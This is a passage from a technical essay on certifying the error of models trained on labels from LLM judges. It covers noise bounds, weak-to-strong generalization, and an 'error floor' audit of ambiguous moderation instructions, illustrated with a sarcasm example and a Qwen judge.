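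An operator who skipped this test would certify a risk of at most 4.5 percent, even though the student got 7 percent of the human-labelled comments wrong. The formula gives 4.5 percent when the bound on disagreement is 6.05 percent and the exact lower bound on the judge's error, ρ, is 1.7 percent. An upper bound on the risk needs a lower bound on ρ because attributing more of the disagreement to the judge leaves less to attribute to the student.

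The argument still fails under weaker assumptions about the noise. Under *Massart noise*, which Diochnos also covers, the flip probability can vary from one comment to another but must stay below one half. A judge that removes every sarcastic comment violates this condition because it flips those comments' labels with probability 1.

At the other extreme, an adversary controls a share of the training examples and can replace both comment and label. Diochnos proves Kearns and Li's result that no learner can guarantee a risk below ε if the adversary's share is at least ε/(1 + ε). The adversary picks a type of comment that makes up a share ε of the stream and adds wrongly labelled copies until both labels are equally common for that type. An adversary with a 4 percent share can prevent any guarantee below about 4.2 percent, however many examples the learner receives. A judge can do similar damage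 without being an adversary if its mistakes are concentrated on one type of comment.

An experiment on medical images shows how much the pattern of mistakes matters. Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, used BiomedCLIP, a model trained on images and text, to label tissue images for cancer, and it was wrong on 27.2 percent of them. They trained student models on 50,000 of its labels plus 10 to 1,000 expert labels, and compared them with students trained on correct labels that they had randomly flipped at the same rate.

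The area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a student ranks a random cancerous image above a random healthy one, was 0.938 to 0.958 with random flips and only 0.841 to 0.854 with BiomedCLIP's own mistakes. Judging by the results for expert labels alone, the randomly flipped labels did as well as 1,000 to 5,000 expert labels, and BiomedCLIP's labels did as well as 50 to 100.

The result reversed on chest X-rays, where students had to detect 15 conditions, most of them rare. With random flips at 28.3 percent, false positives far outnumbered the few true ones. BiomedCLIP's labels only separated abnormal from normal scans, but that distinction was still informative about most of the conditions, and students trained on them scored 0.027 to 0.044 higher. The labels' error rate alone therefore doesn't show how well a student trained on them will perform.

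Language-model judges can have error rates in the same range. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) used a commercial model to label whether answers agreed with their source documents, and 74.9 percent of its labels were right. If the errors were random noise, about four times as many labels would make up for them. The triangle inequality can't certify an error rate below 25 percent for a model trained on such a judge's labels, however many there are.

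### When a student can beat its judge

Student models sometimes correct errors in the labels they were trained on, an effect known as *weak-to-strong generalization*. Lang and colleagues prove that this must happen under certain conditions. Their argument treats the comments with each true label separately. Of the comments that the designer wants to allow, the judge wrongly removes a fraction *a*.

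The argument depends on which comments count as *neighbours*, for example those that are fluent paraphrases of each other. The student is *robust* at a comment if it gives the comment and its neighbours the same label. If the student is robust at a comment that it and the judge both correctly allow, the student must also allow that comment's neighbours, including any that the judge wrongly removes.

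*Expansion* means that there are many such neighbours. Suppose the student allows a share v of the comments that the judge rightly allows, and is robust on those comments. If v exceeds some minimum q, expansion with strength c requires their neighbours to include more than a share cv of the judge's mistakes. This condition has to hold only for sets of comments that a possible student could produce.

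Under these conditions a student can't copy all of the judge's mistakes without treating paraphrases differently or making other errors. Let d be the student's disagreement with the judge on this group of comments, and u the share at which the student is not robust. Provided that the share of comments where it disagrees or is not robust is at most 1 − q − a,

student's error ≤ (d − a(2c′ − 1) + 2c′au) / (1 − 2c′a), where c′ = c/(1 − a + ca).

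As c approaches 0, the bound becomes d + a, the triangle inequality. At c = 1 with a fully robust student, it becomes (d − a)/(1 − 2a), the random-noise formula with ρ = a. Expansion thus covers the range between assuming nothing about the judge's mistakes and assuming they are random. With d = 0.05, a = 0.04 and a fully robust student, the bound is 9 percent as c approaches 0, 5.1 percent at c = 0.5 and 1.1 percent at c = 1. It is below the judge's own error rate of 4 percent only when c exceeds about 0.64.

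Lang and colleagues tested the bound on film reviews. Their teacher was a crude rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and gave no label if the counts were equal. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained sentence representation. The table covers the reviews that the rule labelled, and the student's figures are the worst of five training runs.

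| True label | Teacher's error | Student's disagreement | Measured expansion | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 12% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 29% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The bound correctly predicted that the student would beat its teacher on negative reviews, but did not predict this for positive ones, where the student did slightly worse. The triangle inequality would have given bounds of 23 and 62 percent. But both reported bounds match the formula with u = 0, which assumes the student is robust everywhere, so they are likely somewhat optimistic.

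Finite data can test expansion in principle. Lang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expansion measured on a sample of size n exceeds the true value by at most an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√n and grows with the complexity of the student. Measuring expansion requires true labels, to identify the judge's mistakes, and a way to find neighbours. They used a paraphrasing model and GPT-4 to find neighbours.

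Measuring expansion also requires finding the set of comments with the weakest expansion, which is computationally intractable. Lang and colleagues instead retrained the student on different samples and took the lowest expansion they saw. This can miss the weakest set and overestimate expansion, so the resulting bound is evidence rather than a certificate. An operator who has the human labels to measure expansion can also test the student on them directly, without relying on expansion or robustness. The theory is more useful for explaining when students improve on their judges than for bounding their error.

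The bound seems poorly suited to the website's judge. Most paraphrases of a sarcastic comment are still sarcastic, so the judge removes them too, and their labels don't correct the original error. The judge might keep a literal paraphrase, but a student that has learned to recognise sarcasm from the judge's labels will label the two versions differently, so it is not robust to paraphrasing.

How closely a student can copy its training labels also matters. Lang and colleagues note that a classifier that uses only word counts could reproduce the film rule exactly by putting all its weight on the two words. The student in their experiment couldn't fit the rule's mistakes that closely, but a large language model trained to imitate a judge may be able to fit the judge's.

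### Adding judge labels to expert labels

Adding the judge's labels can help an operator who has few human labels for training and hurt one who has many. Xu and colleagues found that, on the tissue images, a student with only 10 expert labels had an AUC of 0.579, and adding 50,000 of BiomedCLIP's labels raised it to 0.846. With 5,000 expert labels, the same addition lowered the AUC from 0.970 to 0.874. They found that adding the judge's labels went from helping to hurting at about 100 expert labels for tissue images, between 20 and 50 for skin lesions, and between 250 and 500 for chest X-rays.

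Using larger students did not remove the limit. Six architectures with 8 to 89 million parameters all peaked between 0.841 and 0.865 on the tissue images when they had at most 50 expert labels. BiomedCLIP scored 0.84.

Xu and colleagues turn this into a rule that adds the model's labels only if a student trained on expert labels alone scores below one trained almost entirely on the model's labels. The rule was right in 39 of 42 settings, including all 30 where the difference was statistically significant. This record is less impressive because significant differences mostly lie far from the crossover, where the choice is easy. In a separate test with a shorter prompt, the rule narrowly favoured adding BiomedCLIP's labels, but doing so lowered the AUC by about 0.05. The rule also has no finite-sample guarantee.

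Results for text are similar. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), student models trained on human labels did better than those trained on equally many labels from Llama-3.3-70B, an open language model. Training on the full set of Llama's labels narrowed the gap. Training on both kinds of label worked better than using Llama's labels alone for every student model, but rarely better than using human labels alone.

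An operator who can train both versions doesn't need to predict which is better. The operator can test both students on 200 human-labelled comments kept out of training, compute each student's error bound at δ/2, and deploy the one with the smaller bound. For a student with 14 errors, using δ/2 instead of δ raises the exact bound from 10.7 to 11.5 percent.

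## Why labels that hide the intended reading leave an error floor

With 200 human-labelled comments, the operator can bound each student's error and choose between students. An operator who has only the judge's labels may be unable to do either. The instruction "label the comment toxic or safe" does not specify whether sarcastic attacks count as toxic. Anahtarci proves that if the judge would give the same labels whichever answer the designer intended, the worst-case error over the possible targets has a lower limit, an *error floor*. The floor depends on how many comments are open to more than one label, and more labels from the judge do not lower it.

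Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways an instruction can leave a label open. An ambiguous instruction gives too little information to identify a single interpretation, as with sarcasm here. A vague one does not make clear where to draw the line, such as how harsh a criticism must be to count as an attack. They argue that in both cases an item can have more than one correct response. In Anahtarci's model, by contrast, the designer has a single target, so every comment has one right label, but the student can't find out which label that is.

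### Admissible labels and the overlap mass

The theorem needs a set of candidate targets, and Anahtarci takes this set from a language model's own probabilities. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the judge answers y when it receives the instruction and comment x. The operator chooses a threshold τ below one half, and a label is *admissible* for a comment if its probability is at least τ:

A(x) = {y : π(y | x) ≥ τ}.

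The table uses τ = 0.20 and made-up probabilities for six of the ten comments from the earlier example, including all four sarcastic ones.

| | Comment | Probability of "remove" | Admissible labels | f₊ | f₋ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | You are an idiot. | 0.98 | remove | remove | remove |
| 3 | That was a brilliant move, genius. | 0.70 | remove, allow | remove | allow |
| 5 | I disagree with the second paragraph. | 0.03 | allow | allow | allow |
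| 6 | Oh good, another expert has arrived. | 0.60 | remove, allow | remove | allow |
| 8 | Well done, you nearly read the headline. | 0.65 | remove, allow | remove | allow |
| 10 | How brave to post this without checking. | 0.55 | remove, allow | remove | allow |

The *overlap mass* D* is the share of comments with two or more admissible labels:

D* = P[|A(X)| ≥ 2].

If the other four comments have one admissible label each and the ten are typical of the stream, D* is 0.4.

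A labelling of the whole stream is admissible if it gives every comment an admissible label. The last two columns show two such labellings, f₊ and f₋. The labelling f₊ gives each comment its most probable label, while f₋ gives the second most probable label if that label is admissible and otherwise agrees with f₊. The two therefore differ on exactly the comments with two or more admissible labels, and their disagreement rate is D*. No pair of admissible labellings can disagree more often, because any two must agree wherever only one label is admissible.

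With these probabilities, f₊ removes all sarcasm and f₋ allows all of it, so each follows a policy that a designer could hold. But if the judge gave "remove" a probability of 0.45 on comment 10, f₊ would allow that comment while removing the other three, and might not match any consistent policy.

### Labels that do not depend on the target

Supervision is *target-blind* if the comments and labels the student receives have the same joint distribution whichever candidate is the intended target. Anahtarci shows that a judge working from a fixed instruction gives target-blind supervision. The stream determines which comments arrive, and the instruction, the comment and the judge's settings determine the probability of each label. The designer's intention affects neither, so a different target would change which labels count as errors but not the labels themselves.

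A judge can be target-blind and still be right most of the time. Suppose the candidate targets differ on 10 percent of comments. If the judge is wrong on half of those and on 2 percent of the rest, its overall error rate is 5 + 1.8 = 6.8 percent. Many operators would accept that rate, even though the labels don't help tell the candidates apart.

*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) gives labels from fresh coin tosses as a case where learning is clearly impossible. Target-blind labels can also follow a regular pattern. A judge that removes every sarcastic comment produces labels that a student can learn to copy perfectly, but it would produce the same labels if the designer wanted sarcasm allowed.

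The model that determines the admissible labels can differ from the one that labels the training data. For example, the operator could take the candidate targets from one language model and the training labels from another. The bound requires blindness only in the second model's labels.

### The two-point bound

Suppose the designer's target is either f₊ or f₋, and the operator trains a student on m labels from a target-blind judge. Let R₊ and R₋ be the student's risks under the two targets, averaged over the training sample and any randomness in training.

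The training data have the same distribution under both targets. Training uses only these data, so it produces the same students with the same probabilities in both cases.

Now take any one of those students, h. On a comment where f₊ and f₋ differ, h can match at most one of them, so it makes an error under at least one target. Averaging over the stream gives

P[h(X) ≠ f₊(X)] + P[h(X) ≠ f₋(X)] ≥ P[f₊(X) ≠ f₋(X)] = D*.

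This holds for every student that training could produce. Because R₊ and R₋ average over the same students with the same probabilities, the inequality carries over to the averages:

R₊ + R₋ ≥ D*, and therefore max(R₊, R₋) ≥ D*/2.

The result does not depend on the number of labels m, and the proof holds for a student of any size, however the operator trains it.

In the ten-comment example, the floor is 0.2. A student that copies the judge has an error of 0 if the designer wants sarcasm removed and 0.4 if the designer wants it allowed. A student that removes two of the sarcastic comments and allows the other two has an error of 0.2 in both cases, and no student can have an error below 0.2 in both.

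### The exact value over all admissible labellings

The two-point bound uses only two candidates, but the target could be any admissible labelling. The bound is also the same whether a comment has two admissible labels or three, which matters if the website has three labels, say "allow", "hide" and "remove".

Let k(x) be the number of admissible labels for comment x. A system could ignore the judge's training labels and pick one of the k(x) admissible labels at random, each with equal probability. Whichever of them is right, the guess is wrong with probability 1 − 1/k(x). The risk of this strategy is therefore the same for every admissible target:

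V* = E[1 − 1/k(X)].

Anahtarci proves that no learner using target-blind labels can have a lower worst-case risk. The proof uses a small family of admissible labellings that cycle through each comment's admissible labels. Six labellings are enough when there are three possible labels.

| Labelling | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment with two admissible labels | allow | remove | allow | remove | allow | remove |
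| Comment with three admissible labels | allow | hide | remove | allow | hide | remove |

Suppose a die roll decides which of the six labellings is the target. The training data give no information about the roll. On a comment with k admissible labels, each of those labels is right under a fraction 1/k of the six labellings, so any answer from the student is right with probability at most 1/k. The student's risk, averaged over the six targets, is therefore at least V*. At least one target must give a risk as high as the average, so the worst-case risk is also at least V*.

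If 30 percent of comments have two admissible labels and 10 percent have three, D* is 0.4 and the two-point floor is 0.200. The exact value is

V* = 0.3 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 2/3 = 0.217.

V* equals D*/2 when there are two possible labels, and can exceed it by at most a third when there are three. The operator can estimate both quantities from unlabelled comments and the judge's probabilities.

Random guessing reaches V* because the target is fixed before the guess is made. An ordinary trained student always gives the same comment the same label, so its worst-case error is larger. Some admissible labelling disagrees with the student on every comment that has two or more admissible labels, which makes its worst-case error at least D*, or 0.4 here.

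The set of all admissible labellings also includes ones that follow no pattern from one comment to the next, which makes the set so large that blindness hardly affects the result. Even if the student received the target's own labels instead of the judge's, it would learn the right answers only for the comments in the sample. A target without any pattern could still take any admissible label on each new comment, so the worst-case risk would stay close to V* if comments rarely repeat.

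With just f₊ and f₋ as candidates, the floor exists only because the labels are blind to which one is the target. A single human label on a comment where they differ identifies the target. At D* = 0.4, a random sample of ten comments includes at least one such comment with probability 99.4 percent. Human labels can therefore remove the floor quickly if the designer could have meant only a few things, but much more slowly if the possible targets share no structure.

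### No upper certificate from these labels alone

The two-point argument also limits how small a risk an operator can certify. Suppose the operator computes an upper bound u on the student's risk from target-blind labels, and for every admissible target the bound fails with probability at most δ. The data have the same distribution under f₊ and f₋, so by a union bound, u is at least as large as the student's risk under both targets with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The two risks add up to at least D*, so u is then at least D*/2.

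At δ = 0.05 and D* = 0.4, any valid upper certificate must therefore be 0.2 or more in at least 90 percent of samples. The limit is stricter for a finished student with fixed labels, because its risk is at least D* under some admissible target. The certificate must then be 0.4 or more in at least 95 percent of samples. Collecting more labels from the same judge does not change either limit.

Swapping "remove" and "allow" throughout the target showed that no upper certificate below one half is possible without human labels or an assumption about the judge. Here the operator makes such an assumption, that the target is admissible, but still can't certify a low error. A smaller upper bound requires information or assumptions that rule out some of the admissible labellings.

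Human labels provide that information because they depend on the target. In the earlier example, 200 human-labelled comments and 2,000 judge-labelled ones gave an upper bound of 13.8 percent on a student's risk. The same judge could have a floor of 20 percent without contradicting that bound, because the floor limits only what a learner can guarantee from the judge's labels alone.

### How the floor differs from one caused by label noise

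The bound for malicious noise that Diochnos presents uses the same kind of argument, in which an adversary makes the data look the same under two targets. But that floor shrinks with the adversary's share of the training examples, from about 4.2 percent at a share of 4 percent to 1.0 percent at a share of 1 percent, and it is zero when there is no adversary. Random label flips at a rate below one half leave no floor.

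Anahtarci's floor can remain even when the judge makes no mistakes. In the ten-comment example, if the designer wants sarcasm removed, the judge labels every comment correctly, and so does a student that copies it. The floor is still 0.2, because the judge would have given the same labels if the designer had wanted sarcasm allowed.

The contrast is less sharp if the judge's departures from the target count as noise, and Anahtarci classes them as input-dependent noise. The important difference is then what the learner knows in advance. The learning guarantees that Diochnos presents assume that the learner knows or can estimate an upper limit on the noise rate, which excludes targets far from the observed labels. If the operator knew that the judge was wrong on at most 8 percent of comments, f₋ could not be the target, because the judge would be wrong on 40 percent under f₋. Target-blind labels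 don't provide this limit, so the operator has to get it elsewhere.

### Is the judge really target-blind?

Anahtarci assumes blindness throughout rather than estimating it from data. The argument for its relevance is that companies often provide judges through interfaces that conceal how the model works, so an outsider can't observe which reading the judge follows. This is a good reason to think the judge's reading is often unknown. But blindness also requires the labels to be independent of what the designer wants, and this depends on how the designer arrived at the instruction.

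OpenAI's moderation procedure compares the judge's labels with human ones. A designer who wanted sarcasm allowed would probably notice from this comparison that the judge removes it, and would change the instruction's wording. If the designer keeps the wording after this check, the judge's labels are evidence that the designer wants sarcasm removed. Anahtarci's proof assumes that the instruction is the same under every candidate target, which excludes this evidence. This assumption therefore seems most plausible for a rule that someone wrote once and never checked against examples.

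A more general form of the two-point bound covers labels that depend on the target to some extent. Let TV be the total-variation distance between the distributions of the whole training set under f₊ and f₋. Then

max(R₊, R₋) ≥ (D*/2)(1 − TV).

TV is zero under blindness, but if the labels depend on the target even slightly, it approaches 1 as the number of independent labels grows. Suppose one designer wants sarcastic comments removed and another wants them allowed, and the judge would remove 70 percent of them under the first designer's wording and 65 percent under the second's. With 2,500 labels, about 1,000 of them on sarcastic comments, TV is about 0.91 and the lower bound falls from 0.2 to about 0.02. Anahtarci also proves an upper limit of D*(1 − TV), so some learner would keep both risks below 0.04.

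That learner would have to know which removal rate goes with which intention. An operator who sees the judge remove 65 percent of sarcastic comments has no obvious way to tell what the designer intended. In practice, the labels may be of little use even if they are not strictly target-blind.

### The worst case and the designer's actual target

A floor of 0.2 means that no guarantee below 0.2 can hold for every candidate. Because the floor is a worst-case value, it does not bound the student's error at the designer's actual target.

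Minimizing the worst-case error can also be a poor choice for the operator. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the designer wants sarcasm removed and a 10 percent chance that the designer wants it allowed. Copying the judge then has an expected error of 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. Guessing at random on sarcastic comments has the best worst case, but its expected error is 0.2, five times as high.

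Anahtarci answers that the worst case is the right criterion when nobody can defend a probability distribution over the readings, or when the system has to protect against all of them. Credible weights for the readings would give a weighted average error, which the theorem does not bound. This defence of the worst case is reasonable for an outside auditor who can't consult the designer. The website's operator usually can, so a high floor is a good reason for the operator to ask about sarcasm before buying more labels.

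The floor also depends on whether the target is among the candidates. Anahtarci allows for small departures by including labellings that give an inadmissible label to less than a share ζ of comments. Enlarging the set can't lower the worst-case risk, and it raises the best achievable value by at most ζ. If the designer's target departs from the admissible labels much more often, the theorem is still true, but it describes a set that doesn't contain that target.

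### What the threshold and the probabilities measure

The operator chooses τ, and different choices can produce very different floors. Anahtarci constructs a population with three labels in which the judge's probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 on 40 percent of inputs, and 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 on the rest. For any τ above 0.10 and up to 0.45, D* is 0.4, so D*/2 is 0.2. At τ = 0.10, every input has at least two admissible labels, so D*/2 is 0.5. For τ above 0.45, D*/2 is zero.

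Raising τ can only remove admissible labels, so it never increases D*. Anahtarci reports a range of thresholds fixed in advance, which stops an auditor from picking the one with the most striking result but does not show which threshold corresponds to a reading the designer might plausibly hold. Anahtarci also warns that, for real judges, the floor may not stay constant over a wide range of thresholds.

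Anahtarci says explicitly that the judge's probabilities do not measure how likely each reading is to be the intended one, which makes τ harder to choose. π(y | x) is a decoding probability, the chance that the model produces a certain answer, and it can change even if the instruction's meaning stays the same. Suppose the judge gives "remove" a probability of 0.70 and "allow" 0.30 on a sarcastic comment. Halving the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's answers are, changes these to about 0.84 and 0.16. At τ = 0.20, "allow" is no longer admissible, although the instruction is just as unclear about sarcasm as before. Anahtarci therefore requires a new audit after any change to the temperature, prompt or model.

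There is other evidence against treating these probabilities as beliefs about meaning. Purushothama, Min and colleagues, in *Not ready for the bench*, found that language models' interpretations of legal texts shifted with subtle changes to the prompt and were not calibrated to human judgments. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) suggests one reason a language model might represent ambiguity badly. In a simplified linear model, distributions with many valid outputs took longer to learn and were noisier.

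D* can overstate or understate how unclear the instruction is. A judge that doesn't recognise a slang word may divide its probability between two labels even though the designer's rule settles the case, which makes D* too high. If the judge commits to one reading of a disputed term, D* will be too low. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, use the term "ambiguity collapse" for a problem that arises when language models process terms with several genuine meanings, such as "hate speech" in content moderation. If a judge always treats sarcasm as toxic and gives "remove" a probability of 0.99, D* is zero on those comments, even though the designer may have wanted them all allowed.

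## Certifying the error floor from unlabelled inputs

The moderation example used invented values of D*. Anahtarci estimates D* for a real judge, a small language model, and uses the estimate to certify a lower bound on the error floor. The certified floor was 8.4 percent for one wording of a moderation instruction and zero for a paraphrase.

### The audit step by step

Before looking at any data, the operator fixes the judge, the prompt, the threshold τ and the failure probability δ. The operator then draws an audit sample of N comments from the stream and reads the judge's probabilities for "remove" and "allow" on each one. Let D̂ be the share of comments on which both probabilities are at least τ. The certified floor is

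½ × (D̂ − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))),

or zero if this is negative. Subtracting the radius gives a lower limit on D* that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and halving that limit gives a lower limit on the two-point floor, D*/2. If 40 of 100 comments have two admissible labels and δ = 0.05, the radius is 0.136 and the certified floor is 0.132. A D* of exactly 0.4 would mean a floor of 0.2, so the small sample costs the operator about a third of it.

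The operator doesn't have to split the sample or divide δ among candidate targets, because the judge's probabilities and τ fix the two targets the certificate covers, f₊ and f₋, before the operator draws any comments.

The only randomness is in which comments are drawn. The audit assumes but does not test that the sample represents the stream and that the judge's labels are target-blind.

Anahtarci checked the arithmetic on 6,000 constructed inputs, using pairs of labellings with known disagreement rates. The certificate was zero for "divisible by 6" and "divisible by 2 and by 3", which are the same rule. Two ways of judging teaching, by immediate performance and by long-term retention, were constructed to disagree on 40 percent of inputs. For that pair, an audit of 400 inputs certified a floor of 0.166, below the true floor of 0.2. The test used no language model, so it checked only the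 calculation.

### Using the number of admissible labels

When there are three or more possible labels, the exact floor V* can exceed D*/2, and the same audit data can certify it. The operator gives each comment the score 1 − 1/k, where k is its number of admissible labels, and averages the scores to get V̂. With C possible labels, no score can exceed 1 − 1/C, so Hoeffding's radius shrinks by that factor. Writing ε for the radius in the basic certificate, the operator reports the larger of

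V̂ − (1 − 1/C)ε and ½(D̂ − ε).

Both limits hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, because each is a one-sided bound with failure probability δ/2. The two-sided formula for ε already accounts for both.

The second limit can be better than the first when the sample is small. Suppose again that 30 percent of comments have two admissible labels and 10 percent have three, so that V* is 0.217 and D*/2 is 0.2. If the sample has exactly these shares and δ = 0.10, the first limit is 0.135 and the second is 0.139 for an audit of 100 comments. The first has a larger radius, two thirds of ε instead of half, which outweighs its higher starting value until the sample reaches about 150 comments. At 1,000 comments, the limits are 0.191 and 0.181. With only two labels, the limits are always equal.

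### The audit of a Qwen judge

Anahtarci audited Qwen 2.5–3B, an open model with about three billion parameters. The main task was content moderation, with two paraphrases of the instruction, P1 and P2. Two control tasks had rules that left no room for interpretation. Anahtarci fixed the prompts, the controls and six thresholds from 0.10 to 0.40 before the first call to the model.

With P1 at τ = 0.20, both labels were admissible on 29 of 100 inputs. At δ = 0.10 the radius is 0.1224, so the certified floor is (0.29 − 0.1224)/2 = 0.0838. If the judge's labels are target-blind, every student trained on them has an expected error of at least 8.38 percent under some admissible target. The certified floor was zero for P2 and both controls at every threshold.

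Anahtarci acknowledges that the published radius is wider than a lower bound needs. The radius comes from the two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, but the floor uses only one side. The table shows the floor recomputed from the same 29 inputs.

| Bound, at δ = 0.10 | Lower limit on D* | Certified floor |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, two-sided (as published) | 0.168 | 0.084 |
| Hoeffding, one-sided | 0.183 | 0.091 |
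| Exact binomial, one-sided | 0.230 | 0.115 |
| Hoeffding, two-sided, δ divided by 12 | 0.124 | 0.062 |
| Exact binomial, one-sided, δ divided by 12 | 0.187 | 0.094 |

The exact bound is the best choice here because each input either has two admissible labels or does not. Anahtarci suggests an empirical Bernstein bound as a sharper alternative when overlap is rare. At this sample size, that bound would be worse, with a radius of 0.182 and a floor of 0.054.

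The last two rows correct for the number of results. The moderation task had two prompts and six thresholds, so a reader who picks the most interesting of the twelve results should divide δ by 12. The floor at τ = 0.20 still holds after this correction.

The correction is also stricter than necessary. A comment has two admissible labels at threshold τ exactly when its second-largest probability is at least τ, so one prompt's results at all six thresholds lie on a single distribution curve. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the error of a whole curve estimated from independent draws, and its one-sided form has the same radius as Hoeffding's inequality for a single point. Dividing δ between the two prompts gives a radius of 0.1224 again, so all twelve published floors would hold jointly without change. The union bound is still the safer choice for this audit because the audit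 drew its inputs from a fixed pool without replacement.

Another 100 inputs in the pool provide a further check. Anahtarci used them to test whether two written policies fit the admissible labels. The figures from that test imply an overlap of about 0.20 on those inputs and so about 0.245 on all 200, which is above every lower limit in the table.

### What the inputs were

A program generated the moderation inputs to be borderline scenarios. The certificate therefore applies to a synthetic pool, which Anahtarci says plausibly contains more overlap than natural moderation traffic.

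Suppose one in ten comments on the operator's website resembles these scenarios and the rest are clear. D* would then be about 0.029, and a sample of 100 would contain about three comments with two admissible labels. The published formula would certify a floor of zero from that sample, because the observed share would not exceed the radius until the sample reached about 1,800 comments. The exact bound would certify a floor of only about half a percentage point from the same 100 comments.

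An operator could sample only comments that users have reported or moderators have disputed, where overlap is probably more common. The certificate would then give a floor on the student's error for those comments only. To get a floor for the whole stream, the operator multiplies this floor by the share of the stream that those comments make up.

### How the floor moves with the threshold

The floor under P1 falls steadily as τ rises. Anahtarci publishes the floors, and the counts in the table follow from them.

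| Threshold τ | Inputs with two admissible labels, of 100 | Published floor | Floor with δ divided by 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 45 | 0.164 | 0.142 |
| 0.15 | 35 | 0.114 | 0.092 |
| 0.20 | 29 | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| 0.25 | 24 | 0.059 | 0.037 |
| 0.30 | 20 | 0.039 | 0.017 |
| 0.40 | 12 or fewer | 0 | 0 |

Anahtarci also ran a threshold sweep on the constructed population, in which 40 percent of inputs are ambiguous. With 4,000 inputs, the certified floor stayed at 19 percent for every threshold τ from 0.12 to 0.44. If a judge clearly separated ambiguous inputs from clear ones, the floor would show a plateau like this and the choice of τ would matter little. The Qwen judge's second-largest probabilities are spread out, so its floor has no plateau and falls from 16 percent at τ = 0.10 to 4 percent at τ = 0.30.

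The audit gives no reason to prefer one threshold over another, so the column of error floors describes this judge better than the single figure of 8.4 percent.

### The same instruction in other words

The floor fell from 0.084 under P1 to zero under P2, although P2 paraphrases P1 and the judge and inputs were the same. Anahtarci attributes this to the judge putting almost all its probability on one label under P2. The evidence is the average entropy of the two label probabilities, which was 0.291 under P1 and 0.087 under P2. Entropy is zero when the judge is certain and 0.69 when it is evenly divided. A judge that split its probability the same way on every input would have these averages if it gave the less likely label 8.5 percent under P1 and 1.7 percent under P2. The average under P1 is about 3.3 times the average under P2, not an order of magnitude larger as Anahtarci describes it.

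Low entropy alone can't show that P2 hid an ambiguity, because a paraphrase that settled the disputed cases would also lower the judge's entropy. In a separate run where the judge generated its answers, it returned the same label in all 900 answers under P2, on scenarios built to be borderline. That looks more like a default response than careful application of a clearer rule, although a designer who wanted all of these comments treated alike could be satisfied with it.

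Rewording the prompt is the easiest way to lower the certificate, but an operator who tries paraphrases until one certifies zero may have found a wording under which the judge commits firmly to the wrong reading. Anahtarci lists changing the prompt as one way to lower the floor, along with clarifying the instruction and adding supervision that reveals the intended reading, and notes that the certificate does not rank these options. Before switching to P2, the operator should ask the designer about a few of the 29 inputs that had two admissible labels under P1.

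### Reading probabilities from the first token

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before writing each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The audit uses these probabilities rather than the judge's complete answers. Anahtarci takes the probabilities of the two label tokens at the first position and rescales them to add up to 1. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) computes a judge's probability of "yes" in nearly the same way, but first adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that can express each verdict.

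Rescaling can create overlap that has little to do with the judge's verdicts. Suppose the judge usually begins its response with "This comment", and gives "remove" a first-token probability of 0.06 and "allow" 0.02. The rescaled probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, so both labels are admissible at τ = 0.20. But the judge begins with neither word 92 percent of the time, and its eventual verdict might be "remove" in every case.

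*The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) measures how often this problem arises when judges compare two responses. Three judges from the newer Qwen3 family did not start with a verdict on 12 to 49 percent of pairs, compared with under 3 percent for two other small models. When forced to give a verdict on such pairs, the judges tended to pick whichever response came first. Swapping the two responses reversed the forced verdict on 89.7 percent of these pairs, compared with 47.5 percent when the judge could generate its answer first. Measured accuracy changed by less than one point in seven of ten conditions, so an operator who checked only accuracy would probably miss the problem.

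Given these results, an auditor should report the floor together with the rate at which the judge leads with a verdict, as Villuri and colleagues recommend. Measuring that rate takes one pass through the model per input and no labels. The results don't show that the Qwen 2.5 audit went wrong, since that judge labelled single comments and belongs to an earlier model family.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) bounds the average of a yes-or-no label over many texts, some of them ambiguous, by setting all the ambiguous texts to 0 for the lower bound and to 1 for the upper bound. Wrongly counting a clear text as ambiguous only widens this range, so the paper advises researchers to count doubtful texts as ambiguous. But in a lower certificate for the error floor, the same mistake raises the certified floor and can make the certificate false.

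### When the operator sees only answers

Operators who use a judge through a company's interface often can't see its probabilities. According to *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), Gemini did not provide token probabilities at the time, and ChatGPT provided them for at most the five most likely tokens. *Auditing the Judge* mentions a commercial provider that limits them to twenty tokens.

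A limit of this kind does little harm at τ = 0.20 if the judge almost always starts its answer with a label. A token outside the top five has a probability of at most one sixth, which is below the threshold, because five other tokens are at least as likely. If no probabilities are available, the operator has to ask the judge the same question repeatedly and count the answers. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) uses this method and notes that the frequencies are unbiased estimates of the probabilities.

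Unbiased frequencies still put some comments on the wrong side of the threshold. Suppose the operator collects r independent answers for each comment. If "allow" has a probability of 0.19, its frequency will often reach 0.20, and the operator will wrongly count the comment as having two admissible labels. To handle this, Anahtarci chooses a margin ξ and treats comments differently depending on their distance from the threshold.

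Let κ(ξ) be the share of comments on which some label's probability is within ξ of τ. On these comments the bound assumes that the count can always be wrong. On the others, a mistake requires some label's frequency to miss its probability by more than ξ. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of this to 2·exp(−2rξ²) for each label, and a union bound over the C labels multiplies it by C. The radius becomes

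√(ln(2/δ) / (2N)) + κ(ξ) + 2C·exp(−2rξ²).

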